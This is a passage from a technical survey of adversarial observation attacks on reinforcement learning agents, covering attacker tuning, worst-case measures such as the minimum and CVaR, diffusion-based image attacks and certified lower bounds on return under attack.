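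VALT gets these values from a critic that assumes the same soft attack at every later step. The values and the attack must therefore be consistent with each other, which makes this assumption neither pessimistic nor optimistic. With exact calculation and a small α, the attacker would get very close to −5 and −100 in the two-room example. The attacker and victim can share one critic because the attacker gains whatever the victim loses. Nakanishi and colleagues prove that, for a fixed victim, repeated updates converge to a single answer.

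In a large environment, nobody can evaluate the formula for every observation. One version of VALT trains a network to approximate the formula's value, and the other mixes random perturbations with the worst one that a gradient search finds. Neither version needs to collect extra experience in the environment for the attacker.

VALT is a training method, so Nakanishi and colleagues measured robustness with SA-RL and PA-AD. They trained each attack with PPO and again with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old experience. The attacks ranked differently from agent to agent:

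| Victim | SA-RL with PPO | SA-RL with SAC | PA-AD with PPO | PA-AD with SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ordinary PPO | 871 | 2,828 | 1,460 | 2,683 |
| Walker2d, PPO with a smoothness penalty | 4,101 | 293 | 3,967 | 281 |
| Ant, ordinary SAC | −725 | −1,953 | −7 | −1,047 |
| Ant, WocaR-PPO | 1,526 | 2,847 | 896 | −637 |

For the Walker2d agent, the choice between SA-RL and PA-AD made almost no difference, while changing the algorithm that trained the attacker lowered the score by more than 3,600 points.

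The experiments also compared learned attacks with a PGD attack that uses the agent's own critic. On HalfCheetah, an ordinary SAC agent scored 3,424 points under the critic-based attack and −51 under the best learned attack. One of the VALT agents instead scored lower under the critic-based attack, with 4,647 points against 5,216 under the best learned one. VALT's critic already estimates returns under attack, so an attacker that uses it no longer makes the pessimistic assumption. Across all four robots, the critic-based attack gave the lowest score for four of eight VALT agents and none of the four ordinary SAC agents. But it also did so for two of four SAC agents that had only a smoothness penalty, so better Q-values may not fully explain the difference.

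### Attacks that aim at safety violations

Some agents must respect safety limits while collecting reward. Researchers record violations, such as speeding, as a separate cost, and an attacker may try to raise this cost instead of lowering the return. Two attacks from 2026 try to raise the cost without learning from the victim's behaviour under attack, so both need other assumptions about that behaviour.

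Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, assume an attacker that has no access to the victim's network and cannot query it while preparing the attack. The attacker has 20 recordings of safe behaviour and its own copy of the environment. From these it trains three models:

- a score that is high for states unlike those in the recordings;
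- a surrogate policy that stands in for the victim;
- a model that predicts the next observation from the current one and an action.

At each step, the attacker looks for the alteration that would make the surrogate choose an action leading to the highest-scoring next observation, then shows the real victim the altered observation. The attacker assumes that the victim reacts to altered observations much as the surrogate does, but assumes nothing about behaviour after the next step, because the score covers only the next observation.

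In simulated driving and flying tasks, the attack caused more violations than random noise in 12 of 15 conditions. In seven of those, it also beat two attacks that use the victim's own critics. On a small physical robot, it drove the victim off the track in 17 of 19 runs, while random noise did so in none of its five runs.

In a task where a drone flies in a circle, an attack that looked only one step ahead caused a lower total cost at larger budgets. The drone broke the safety limit in a larger share of its steps, but the total fell because up to 94% of episodes ended early. An attacker trained on the total cost would have had a reason to keep the drone flying.

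The attack in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* targets teams in which the attacker can alter the observations of only some members. It has two stages, like the attack with a deceptive policy. First, it chooses actions for the compromised members by solving

max over their actions, min over the teammates' responses, of Q(s, all actions),

where one version uses the cost critic for Q and limits each teammate's response to a small change in its normal action. It then alters the compromised members' observations to bring their actions close to the chosen ones.

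Q comes from the team's critic without an attack, so this attacker makes the pessimistic assumption about all later steps. It is also pessimistic about the current step, since it expects the other members to reduce the harm as much as they can. But their policies are fixed and their observations are accurate, so they cannot respond until the next step. The assumed response is a guess about how they will react once the compromised members start to misbehave.

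Guessing how the teammates will respond seems to help the attack a little. With three of six members of a simulated robot-hand team compromised, the attack raised the average cost from 0 to 21.4, compared with 18.6 for an attack that ignores the teammates' response. Both standard deviations were above 9. The team's reward stayed slightly above its normal level, so someone monitoring only the reward would not have noticed the attack.

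## How attacker tuning changes the measured worst case

An attacker's strength depends on its training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the network's weights. With poor settings, the attacker learns little and a fragile agent looks robust. To find the strongest attacker, Nakanishi and colleagues made about seventy training runs per agent with different settings and random seeds. Other tests used 30, 50 or 216 attackers. In September 2026, Andam and colleagues published a search that used 2,328 attackers for every agent.

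### The design of the search

They trained PPO agents on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d with six defences:

- SA-Reg penalises the agent if its behaviour changes within the budget.
- Radial trains the agent on an upper bound on its loss under attack.
- WocaR-RL favours actions with a high estimated worst-case value.
- SA-ATLA trains the agent and an SA-RL attacker in turn.
- PA-ATLA does the same with a PA-AD attacker.
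- Advis, their own method, reweights recordings of undisturbed play to estimate the return under attack, and uses the estimate in training.

This gave 18 agents, all with the same size of network and 2 million training steps. Andam and colleagues attacked each one with SA-RL, PA-AD and Robust Sarsa, which learns the victim's Q-values from undisturbed play. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, ran the same search on further agents and listed what it costs per agent:

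| Attack | Settings in the grid | Attackers | Training steps per attacker | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Sarsa | 144 | 432 | 200,000 or 1 million | 172 |
| SA-RL | 200 | 600 | 2 million | 275 |
| PA-AD | 432 | 1,296 | 2 million | 935 |

The grids contain 776 settings, with three attackers for each. For PA-AD, the three differ only in their random seed, and the other two numbers fit the same pattern. Testing one agent took 1,382 CPU-hours, whereas training one took one to five hours.

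Every attacker played 1,000 episodes against its victim. Its score is the interquartile mean, the average over the middle half of the episodes. Because this score leaves out the worst episodes, the search for the worst attacker can overlook rare failures. If an attack makes a robot fall in a fifth of its episodes, all of those falls can land in the discarded lowest quarter, and the score hardly changes.

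### Settings that work against one agent often fail against another

Andam and colleagues ranked the 432 PA-AD settings by the damage they did to each of six defended agents and kept the strongest 5% for each, about 22 settings. They compared these lists using Jaccard similarity, the number of settings two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. If two lists of 22 share 4 settings, the similarity is 4/40, or 0.1. The similarities were low, so a tester who copies the best settings from an earlier study may end up with a weak attacker.

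Some of the low overlap could be due to chance. If many settings are almost equally strong, small random differences determine which reach the top 5%. Comparing the lists from two random seeds against the same agent would show how large this effect is.

A small search can easily miss a rare weakness. Suppose 2% of the settings produce an attacker that finds it. A tester who tries 30 settings at random misses it 55% of the time (0.98³⁰). The chance of missing it falls to 36% with 50 settings and about 1% with 216.

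Still, a tester may not need a full grid search. Andam and colleagues repeated the Robust Sarsa search against their PA-ATLA agents with 7, 14, 28 and 56 randomly drawn combinations of settings. No random search found a stronger attack than the grid had, but the larger ones came close. Robust Sarsa has only three settings to tune, so this result may not hold for SA-RL and PA-AD, which have five each.

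Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *WMAttack*, also found that tuning matters a great deal. They attacked agents that learn a model of their environment and use it to make decisions. A language model guided the search for attack settings, drawing on earlier trials and on settings that had worked in similar tasks. The average normalised drop in reward rose from 0.45 with randomly chosen settings to 1.03 with the guided search on 26 Atari games, and from 0.35 to 0.68 on 20 control tasks. The kind of attack that was most often strongest differed between Atari and the control tasks. However, the search could also change the perturbation budget, so larger perturbations may account for part of the gain.

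### The minimum and the worst few per cent

After running thousands of attackers, a tester has to summarize their scores in one number. Andam and colleagues argue against using the mean or the median. In one comparison of five agents, the same agent ranked first on both measures, even though a few attackers made it fail catastrophically and another agent had no such failures.

They recommend the minimum over attackers and the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. CVaR at level α is the average score over the most damaging fraction α of the attackers. For example, suppose agent A scores 4,000 against 97 attackers and 200 against the other 3, while agent B scores 3,000 against all 100:

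| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3,886 | 3,000 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 3,430 | 3,000 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 1,720 | 3,000 |
| Minimum | 200 | 3,000 |

The minimum is the best available estimate of an agent's true worst case, since an average over several attackers, such as CVaR, can't be lower than the lowest score among them. CVaR also depends on the choice of grid. If a tester adds a thousand useless settings, the worst 5% includes more attackers, some of them weaker, so CVaR rises while the minimum stays the same.

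CVaR helps show how many attackers do serious damage. Andam and colleagues also trained some agents with A3C, a relative of A2C, and attacked them with Robust Sarsa. On Walker2d, the SA-Reg agent's lowest score was 714 and its average over the worst 5% of attackers was 993, so relatively few settings brought it close to its lowest score. The Radial agent's figures were 1,726 and 1,766, which means that many settings did about the same damage to it.

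The choice of measure can change which defence looks better. Among the PPO agents on Walker2d, the minimum was 401 for SA-Reg and 2,155 for Advis. But SA-Reg had the higher CVaR at every level from just above 2% up to 10%, the highest level plotted. A tester who averaged over the worst 5% would have preferred SA-Reg, despite its much lower minimum.

### What the main results show about the two assumptions

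The table gives the lowest score that each kind of attack achieved, with the lowest of the three in bold:

| Task and defence | No attack | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (ε = 0.15), SA-Reg | 4,903 | **3,796** | 3,940 | 3,797 |
| HalfCheetah, Radial | 4,054 | **4,028** | 4,037 | 4,033 |
| HalfCheetah, SA-ATLA | 5,401 | 974 | **343** | 447 |
| HalfCheetah, PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 2,577 | **1,934** | 2,115 |
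| HalfCheetah, WocaR-RL | 5,666 | 401 | **−89** | 51 |
| HalfCheetah, Advis | 4,781 | 4,119 | 4,282 | **4,111** |
| Hopper (ε = 0.075), SA-Reg | 3,555 | 1,363 | **1,129** | 1,141 |
| Hopper, Radial | 3,487 | **859** | 888 | 937 |
| Hopper, SA-ATLA | 3,261 | **869** | 1,452 | 896 |
| Hopper, PA-ATLA | 3,106 | **615** | 772 | 856 |
| Hopper, WocaR-RL | 3,317 | **596** | 761 | 727 |
| Hopper, Advis | 2,600 | 1,613 | **1,569** | 1,642 |
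| Walker2d (ε = 0.05), SA-Reg | 6,129 | 803 | **401** | 591 |
| Walker2d, Radial | 3,114 | **543** | 792 | 824 |
| Walker2d, SA-ATLA | 6,132 | **222** | 379 | 418 |
| Walker2d, PA-ATLA | 5,781 | **1,624** | 4,701 | 3,737 |
| Walker2d, WocaR-RL | 6,403 | **185** | 257 | 284 |
| Walker2d, Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | **2,155** | 3,620 |

Robust Sarsa is the only one of the three attacks that makes the pessimistic assumption, rating each action as if the interference ended after the current step. Surprisingly, it was the strongest attack against 10 of the 18 agents. SA-RL was strongest against 7 and PA-AD against 1, even though PA-AD had three times as many attackers as Robust Sarsa.

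The count overstates Robust Sarsa's advantage. In eight of the 18 cases, the strongest attack beat the next strongest by less than 100 points. Robust Sarsa and SA-RL were each strongest in five of the other ten.

Many of the scores also varied widely between episodes. The WocaR-RL agent on Walker2d scored 185 under Robust Sarsa with a standard deviation of 1,907, so some episodes must have earned thousands of points while most earned very little. Even with 1,000 episodes, the standard error is roughly 60 points, so the differences between 185, 257 and 284 may be due to chance. The lowest of several hundred noisy scores is also likely to be somewhat too low. Neither problem could explain the gaps of more than 2,000 points for the PA-ATLA agent on Walker2d.

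A tester who ran only SA-RL against that agent would have trained 600 attackers and reported a worst-case score of 4,701, or 81% of the agent's normal score. Robust Sarsa reduced the score to 28% of normal. Robust Sarsa alone could also mislead a tester, since its estimate of the Advis agent's worst-case score on Walker2d was at least 1,034 points too high.

In the companion paper, Andam and colleagues tested 15 more agents, which combined several defences or adjusted the strength of their defence during training. Robust Sarsa was the strongest attack against seven, SA-RL against five and PA-AD against three. But Robust Sarsa's lead was never more than 70 points, while SA-RL or PA-AD led by more than 100 points against five agents. This may be partly because Andam and colleagues first discarded candidates that did badly against 40 Robust Sarsa attackers, which favours agents that resist that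 attack.

In both papers, the final agent for each defence was the candidate with the best results under attack. This makes the reported worst cases look better, because it favours agents whose weaknesses the search happened to miss. A new set of attackers might lower these agents' scores further.

### Possible reasons for Robust Sarsa's strength

The search didn't test why one attack beats another, so explanations are hypotheses. One is that defended agents behave almost the same under attack, so their own Q-values stay nearly correct. This fits the SA-Reg, Radial and Advis agents on HalfCheetah, which kept at least three quarters of their normal scores. Against them, Robust Sarsa was the strongest attack or came within 8 points of it. But the hypothesis doesn't fit Robust Sarsa's five clear wins. The victim lost more than 70% of its normal score in each, so its Q-values without an attack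 were far too high for its return under attack.

Differences between the tasks may matter more. In Hopper and Walker2d a fall ends the episode, while in HalfCheetah the episode continues. All five of Robust Sarsa's clear wins were on Hopper and Walker2d, and three of SA-RL's five were on HalfCheetah. If a force makes the robot fall at once, that force's low Q-value is correct whatever the attacker would have done afterwards. The pessimistic assumption may therefore do little to weaken an attack when a single quick mistake causes most of the harm.

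A Q-network may also be easier to train than an attacker, because Robust Sarsa doesn't have to discover a harmful sequence of perturbations by trial and error. The results for PA-ATLA on Walker2d support this. SA-RL's network can in principle output any permitted observation, including the ones Robust Sarsa used to lower the score to 1,624, but none of its 600 training runs found that attack.

SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA agents train against learned attackers and may become good at resisting only those. Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, using random noise at a budget of 0.15, twice the usual budget for Hopper. On Hopper, a PA-ATLA agent's score fell from 3,449 to 1,564, while a WocaR-PPO agent's rose from 3,136 to 3,242. In the 2026 search, Robust Sarsa was the strongest attack against both kinds of ATLA agent on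 Hopper and Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, however, SA-RL was the strongest against both, including the agent that had trained against it.

On other tasks, learned attackers can be much stronger than attacks that target only the current step. In a simulated motorway task, Belaire and colleagues found that a Radial agent scored 28.6 without an attack, 15.0 under PGD and 2.4 under an attacker trained by Q-learning. The trained attacker slightly shifted the apparent positions of nearby cars, so its budget wasn't identical to PGD's.

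The 2026 search provides no evidence about the optimistic assumption, because it didn't include the two-stage attack. The library that Andam and colleagues released with the search offers random noise, MAD, the critic attack, Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD. The results table also contains no undefended agents, which are the victims a deceptive policy should control best. Imitation would probably achieve little against the Radial agent on HalfCheetah, which lost less than 1% of its score. The SA-ATLA agent on Walker2d, whose score fell from 6,132 to 222, would be a more interesting test.

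### Attacks that leave the ε-ball

The result of even a thorough search applies only to the alterations the search allowed. Under the Robust Sarsa attack, Andam and colleagues' Advis agent on Walker2d scored 3,190 at a budget of 0.05, 1,936 at 0.075 and 910 at 0.1. The kind of alteration can matter even more than its size.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that attacks within a fixed distance ε of the true image rarely change what the image shows. In a driving simulator, they used PGD to change every pixel by up to 15/255. The resulting image was visibly noisy but still showed the pedestrians at the crossing. Their own attack, SHIFT, can remove the pedestrians from the image.

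SHIFT uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image over many small steps. Sun, Liu and colleagues train it on undisturbed play to generate the next image from the last few images and actions. During an attack, two further adjustments guide each step:

- The gradient of the victim's Q-value, Q^π(s, π(s̃)), pushes the image s̃ towards one that causes a bad action, as in the corrected critic attack.
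- A second network, trained to reproduce normal images, pushes s̃ away from anything it reproduces poorly, which keeps the image realistic.

The victim's own Q-values guide SHIFT, so it makes the pessimistic assumption about later steps, even though it allows much larger changes to the image.

The attack has two versions. SHIFT-O generates each image from what really happened, so most of the scene remains accurate. SHIFT-I generates each image from what the victim has seen so far, so the victim can see a series of events that never happened. At a crossing, SHIFT-O removes the pedestrian from the image, while SHIFT-I shows a car that has already passed the crossing.

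The difference is clear against DP-DQN, a defence that uses a diffusion model to clean up altered images before the agent acts on them. In the Atari game Freeway, where an ordinary DQN agent scores 34.1 without an attack, the results were:

| Attack on the DP-DQN agent | Score | Steps on which the action changed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 3% |
| PA-AD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 10% |
| Rotating the image by 1 degree | 27.2 | 27% |
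| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 23% |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51% |

Rotation changed the agent's action slightly more often than SHIFT-O did but cost it fewer points.

SHIFT's scores are not the worst case for the images it is allowed to generate. In Freeway, SHIFT-I reduced the ordinary DQN agent's score to 12.2 when the Q-values guided every image and to 6.2 when they guided only a quarter of them. An attacker that may use the guidance at every step can also skip it, so the strongest such attacker would have reduced the score to 6.2 or less.

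A low worst-case return under realistic images also doesn't imply a low one within an ε-ball, or vice versa, because neither set of images contains the other. Erasing a small object might change 30 pixels by 0.5 each, far more than an ℓ∞ budget of 15/255 allows. That change has an ℓ2 length of only 2.7, though, compared with 4.9 for changing all 7,056 pixels of an 84 × 84 image by 15/255. Many noisy images inside the ε-ball, in turn, look unrealistic.

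Sun, Liu and colleagues describe a three-way conflict between changing what an image shows, keeping it consistent with earlier images and keeping it close to the true state. SHIFT-O can make a pedestrian vanish abruptly, which a sensitive detector might flag. SHIFT-I avoids such jumps, but checking the image against the true state even once would reveal the attack. The worst case for a real agent therefore depends partly on how it checks its observations.

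### Attacks held short of the worst case

Training a robust agent may require an attacker weaker than the strongest one. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a narrow bridge. If an attack hides all useful information while the agent is crossing, no policy can succeed and the agent learns nothing. The same attack on open ground leaves the agent time to recover.

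The paper therefore limits the attack in each situation. For a state s and action a, let Q_normal be the best return any policy could still get without an attack, and Q_worst the best it could get if it adapted to the strongest permitted attack. An attack preserves a share α of the reward if an adapted policy can still get at least

Q_worst + α(Q_normal − Q_worst).

With Q_normal = 100, Q_worst = 20 and α = 0.6, the agent must still be able to get a return of 68 under the attack. If α is 0, the strongest attack is allowed, and if α is 1, the agent must be able to do as well as normal. These values assume that the agent adapts to the attack, so Q_worst is usually higher than the worst case for a fixed victim.

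No one knows the best adapted policy for a walking robot, so the method uses a slowly updated copy of the agent instead. A network estimates the copy's return for different perturbation sizes. At each step, the attacker compares 40 sizes and finds the largest one that leaves enough reward. It then draws the actual size at random, usually below this limit but sometimes above it. An ordinary gradient attack on the agent's critic sets the direction of the perturbation.

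In tests on HalfCheetah, agents trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 did well over a wide range of attack strengths, and α = 0.6 gave the best results. Agents trained at one fixed strength were robust mainly at that strength. Drawing the strength at random from the whole range helped, but those agents still scored lower than the best reward-preserving one, with and without an attack. The main tests used the same single-step gradient attack for training and evaluation, so they show which training method works better against that attack. An attacker tuned separately against each agent could push scores much lower.

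## Bounding the worst case without an attack

However many attackers a tester trains, the lowest score they find is only an upper limit on the true worst case. A lower limit has to come from a proof. Researchers call it a certificate: a return that the victim provably keeps, on average, under every attack within the budget. For a given victim and budget,

certificate ≤ reachable minimum ≤ return under any attack.

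If the strongest attack leaves a robot with 900 points and a certificate guarantees 850, the attack is at most 50 points short of the worst case. If the certificate guarantees only 100, either the attack is weak or the certificate is too cautious, and the two numbers aren't enough to determine which.

The environment minimum is a certificate that takes no work to obtain, but it is usually far too low to help, except in the Atari games where an attack reached it. A useful certificate has to account for how the particular victim responds to altered observations.

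### Exact solutions in small environments

With few states, one can compute the reachable minimum exactly by applying Zhang and colleagues' formula over and over. For a victim that always responds to an observation with the same action, *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, the paper that introduced the WocaR-RL defence, writes this calculation in terms of Q-values:

Q(s, a) = average over s′ of [r + γ × min over a′ in A(s′) of Q(s′, a′)].

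A(s′) contains every action that some permitted observation makes the victim take in state s′. The paper proves that each round of this calculation multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds remove at least 99% of the error.

The calculation bounds the worst-case value even if it is stopped early. It gives an upper bound if it starts from the victim's own Q-values, and a lower bound if it starts from the lowest conceivable value, −max|R|/(1 − γ). Further iterations can only tighten these bounds.

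Venkatesh and colleagues tested agents against learned attackers, although their grid was small enough to compute the worst case exactly. The grid has 5 × 5 cells. The agent loses 1 point for each ordinary move, gains 10 for reaching the gold and loses 10 for hitting the bomb. An episode ends at the gold, at the bomb or after 1,000 steps. The attacker can report the agent's true cell or a neighbouring one. If the agent reacts only to the reported cell, working backwards from the last step would take at most 25 cells × 5 reports × 1,000 steps = 125,000 look-ups.

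For each of 500 training runs, Venkatesh and colleagues took the agent's lowest score across 21 learned attackers and play without an attack. These lowest scores averaged −969 for ordinary Q-learning agents. The lowest possible score in the environment is −1,009, which an agent gets by wandering for 999 steps and then hitting the bomb, so the ordinary agents' true worst case is at most 40 points lower on average.

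A more cautious agent tracks every cell it could be in and picks the action with the best worst-case value over them. These agents averaged −744, which leaves up to 265 points unexplained. An exact solution is harder to compute for them because their actions also depend on the set of cells they are tracking. There are 2²⁵ possible sets, which makes about 840 million combinations of a set and a true cell, although only a small share can occur in play.

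The learned attackers missed the strongest attack on many of the cautious agents. For 268 of the 500, the return was lower without an attack than under any of the 21 attackers, even though an attacker could have matched the return without an attack by always reporting the true cell. One reason is that Venkatesh and colleagues trained the attackers against only three runs of each kind of agent and reused those attackers on the rest. What an attacker could observe also mattered, since the cautious agents averaged −159 against attackers that saw only the true cell and −435 against attackers that also saw the tracked set.

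### Bounding the network's outputs

A robot's sensor readings are continuous, so no one can list every permitted observation. One can instead calculate limits on the network's outputs that hold for all of them. The simplest method, interval propagation, starts with the range of each input and computes a range for each unit, layer by layer.

Interval propagation gives ranges that always include every value an attacker can cause, but they are often much too wide. Suppose a sensor reads 0.5 and the budget is 0.1, so the attacker can show anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Two units, u and v, both copy this reading, and a robot vacuum cleaner goes to the kitchen if u − v + 0.1 is positive and to the stairs otherwise. The sum is always 0.1, so the robot always goes to the kitchen. Interval propagation treats u and v as if they could vary separately, and gives a range from −0.1 to 0.3. Because this range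 includes negative values, it can't rule out the robot going to the stairs.

Convex relaxation methods usually give tighter limits because they keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs, so u and v cancel in the example. If a unit is nonlinear, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, the method encloses its output between straight lines. WocaR-RL and Andam and colleagues both use the auto_LiRPA software library for this. The calculation takes only a constant factor more work than running the network normally.

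The output limits give a set of actions that includes every action the attacker can cause, and perhaps others. For a DQN, the set excludes any action whose highest possible output is below the lowest possible output of another action. For a walking robot, the set is a range of forces for each joint, which may include combinations that no single observation produces.

WocaR-RL uses this larger set in place of A(s′). With exact values for every state, the result is a true lower bound, since extra actions can lower the minimum but never raise it. How low the bound is depends on the output limits. In the two-room example at the small budget, limits too loose to exclude Jump would give a certificate of −100. The true worst case is −5, so the certificate would be valid but 95 points too low.

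The critic that WocaR-RL trains only estimates the worst case. It is a neural network fitted to sampled steps, so its values can be too high or too low. For continuous forces, the method searches for the minimum with 50 steps of gradient descent, and if the search stops before reaching it, the estimate is too high. The proof also assumes a victim that doesn't act at random. The estimate is useful for training, but a developer can't report it as a guarantee. WocaR-RL agents still lost nearly all their reward to well-tuned attackers on two of three robots.

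Some earlier methods compute sound bounds, but on the victim's own Q-values. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* points out that an action that looks safe by these values can lead to states where later attacks do great harm. These bounds therefore rely on the pessimistic assumption too, and don't certify the return under a continuing attack.

### Formulas for the largest possible loss

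One can also limit the loss with a formula, using only how much the attacker can change the victim's behaviour. The theorem behind MAD does this. Andam and colleagues found that its constant was wrong and derived a corrected version:

R(π) − (reachable minimum) ≤ 2 max|R| / (1 − γ)² × (average total variation distance).

Here max|R| is the largest absolute one-step reward, and the distance is between the victim's normal behaviour and its behaviour under the strongest attack. With γ = 0.99, the constant is 20,000 × max|R|, compared with 19,802 × max|R| in the original.

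Andam and colleagues also replaced the largest distance in any state with an average over the states the victim visits when nobody attacks it. This matters more than the change to the constant, because a DQN's distance is 1 wherever the attack changes the action, and a single such state made the original bound useless. A state that the victim rarely visits adds little to the new bound.

The bound is still about as loose as the original. With γ = 0.99, it is informative only if the average distance is below 1%. The distance has to be below 0.1% to guarantee a loss of at most a tenth of the largest possible difference between two policies' returns. For a robot with one joint and normally distributed forces, the attack could then shift the average force by only about 0.25% of the force's standard deviation.

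A second bound by Andam and colleagues includes the advantages of the actions that the attacker causes, so it partly measures harm and not just change. But it also adds a penalty of 19,800 times the largest advantage times the average distance, which comes from the same theorem as the bound for the two-stage attack. Andam and colleagues use these formulas to design training objectives, where a loose constant matters little because developers tune the weight of each term.

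### Searching every path the attacker could cause

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify the return by searching through possible episodes. They first modify the agent. For every observation, it averages its Q-values over 10,000 noisy copies and takes the action with the highest average. The averages can't change abruptly, so the best action is safe from any perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

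r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)].

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and q₁ and q₂ are the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 1, q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.6, the radius r is 0.29.

In Pong, the radius was largest while the ball flew towards the agent, when every move mattered, and small just after the ball set off towards the opponent. A certificate that requires every action to stay the same would often fail because of changes that cost nothing. The search instead allows the changes and works out what they cost:

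1. In each state, calculate a similar radius for every other action, and keep the actions whose radius is within the budget.
2. Follow each of these actions to the next state and repeat, which builds a tree of possible episodes.
3. Report the lowest return in the tree.

The tree may include actions that no attacker can cause, so the result can be too low. But the returns come from the environment, so the result doesn't depend on an accurate critic.

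The method's main drawback is computing time, which in the worst case grows exponentially with episode length. Wu and colleagues limited episodes to 200 steps in Atari and 10 in CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and some searches still took four to five days. The method also needs a deterministic environment and certifies only one starting state at a time. If rewards can't be negative, the search can drop any path that has already collected more than the lowest return found so far. Wu and colleagues suggest that a strong attack could speed up the search by supplying a low return at the start.

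The guarantee is also weaker than it seems, because the averages come from random samples. Wu and colleagues allow a 5% chance of error at each state the attacker can affect, and give the overall confidence as 0.95^N for N such states, which is 60% for 10 states and 0.6% for 100. They expect N to be small in practice, but their attacker may alter every observation. Allowing a 0.025% chance of error per state would give about 95% confidence for 200 states. With 10,000 samples, this would raise the safety margin on each average only from 1.2% to 2.0% of the range of Q-values.

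### Agents that add noise to their own observations

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the search by having the agent add random noise to each observation before it acts. An attacker's small changes are then hard to tell apart from the noise. If the agent achieves some result with probability p without an attack, such as winning a round of Pong, then under any attack it still achieves it with probability at least

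Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

B limits the ℓ2 length of all the perturbations in an episode combined, and the attacker can divide it between the steps in any way. An agent that normally wins 99% of rounds is guaranteed to win at least 91% if B = σ, 63% if B = 2σ and 25% if B = 3σ. To certify an average score, Kumar and colleagues apply the formula to the probability of exceeding each possible score. They estimate these probabilities from 10,000 episodes, and the certificate holds with 95% confidence.

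The proof covers attackers that react to everything that has happened so far. Kumar and colleagues show that the worst case for the bound is an attacker that uses its whole budget to change one number in the first observation. They also construct an environment and a policy for which the formula gives the exact worst case, so no better formula exists without further assumptions about the task.

CROP includes similar bounds, such as one on the median score, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover attackers that adapt during the episode. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues does. An attacker with a budget of ε at each of H steps never exceeds a total budget of B = ε√H, and with this value of B their formula gives the same bound against adaptive attackers.

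Budgets that look small at each step can be very large over an episode. Suppose an attacker may change each of an image's 7,056 pixels by 0.0002, as in the Pong experiments of Sun, Zheng and colleagues. Over 100 images, B is then 0.0002 × √705,600, or about 0.17. To keep B/σ at 1, the noise the agent adds to each pixel would have to be 840 times as large as the attacker's change. Wu and colleagues found that noise between 0.01 and 0.03 suited most of their Pong agents. With σ = 0.03, the guaranteed win rate would be below 0.1% for an agent that normally wins 99% of rounds.

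Another weakness is that Kumar and colleagues got useful certificates for a single round of Pong but not for a full game to 21 points. The formula has to hold even in an environment where one early perturbation ruins everything that follows. But in Pong each round is almost a fresh start, so an attacker has to use some of the budget in every round.

### Later certificates

In *ReCePS*, Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) look for the lowest average return among all distributions of episodes within a given statistical distance of the noisy agent's normal episodes. Standard software can solve this convex optimisation problem. They report higher certificates than policy smoothing, especially in the Atari game Freeway, and also cover budgets in other norms. With unlimited samples, however, no method that uses only the noisy agent's scores could improve on policy smoothing for an ℓ2 budget, because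 the worst case that Kumar and colleagues constructed can match policy smoothing's formula at every score at once. Any real advantage for an ℓ2 budget must therefore come from how the two methods handle a limited number of episodes.

*CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) trains the agent itself to be easier to certify. The paper notes that certified returns fall quickly to zero as the budget grows, and that noise also lowers the agent's normal score. Its training method adds a term that enlarges the certified radius at each step, and it raised the certified return to as much as twice that of earlier methods. This helps developers who can retrain the agent, but it doesn't bound the worst case of an existing agent.

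An average can also hide rare failures. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend ReCePS to a score that gives bad episodes more weight:

(1/β) × ln(average of exp(β × return)), with β below 0.

An agent that gets 100 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest averages 90, but with β = −0.1 this score is only 23. Agents that Li and colleagues trained to avoid risk generally had higher certificates, particularly at large budgets. With too much risk aversion, the agents became overly conservative and their certificates fell again.

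### Certified and attacked scores for the same agents

Few papers report a certificate and an attack for the same agent and budget, and those that do mostly plot the scores as curves. The table includes the two GridWorld results, with the environment minimum as the certificate:

| Agents | Certificate | Attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, ordinary | −1,009 | −969, lowest of 22 results | 40 |
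| GridWorld, cautious | −1,009 | −744, lowest of 22 results | 265 |
| Atari and CartPole, CROP | tree search | 10-step PGD | zero over a wide range of budgets |
| Motorway driving, CROP with much noise | tree search | 10-step PGD | clear for two defences |
| Policy smoothing | formula for B/σ | attack using Q-values | large |

The zero gaps in CROP are the strongest results here. Where the tree search and PGD give the same score, that score is the agent's true worst case from that starting state. A zero gap is less informative if both scores are 0, because 0 is a lower bound for every agent in a game without negative rewards. Agents with the same score under PGD sometimes had very different certified lower bounds.

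For the policy-smoothing agents, Kumar and colleagues couldn't tell whether the certificate was too low or the attack too weak. Both are plausible. Their attack picks the action with the victim's lowest Q-value and interferes only when the expected loss is large enough, so it combines the pessimistic assumption with a timing rule. It also plans for the average of 128 noise samples, while the agent acts on a single sample that the attacker can't predict. An attacker trained against the noisy agent might reduce its reward further, bringing it closer to the certificate.

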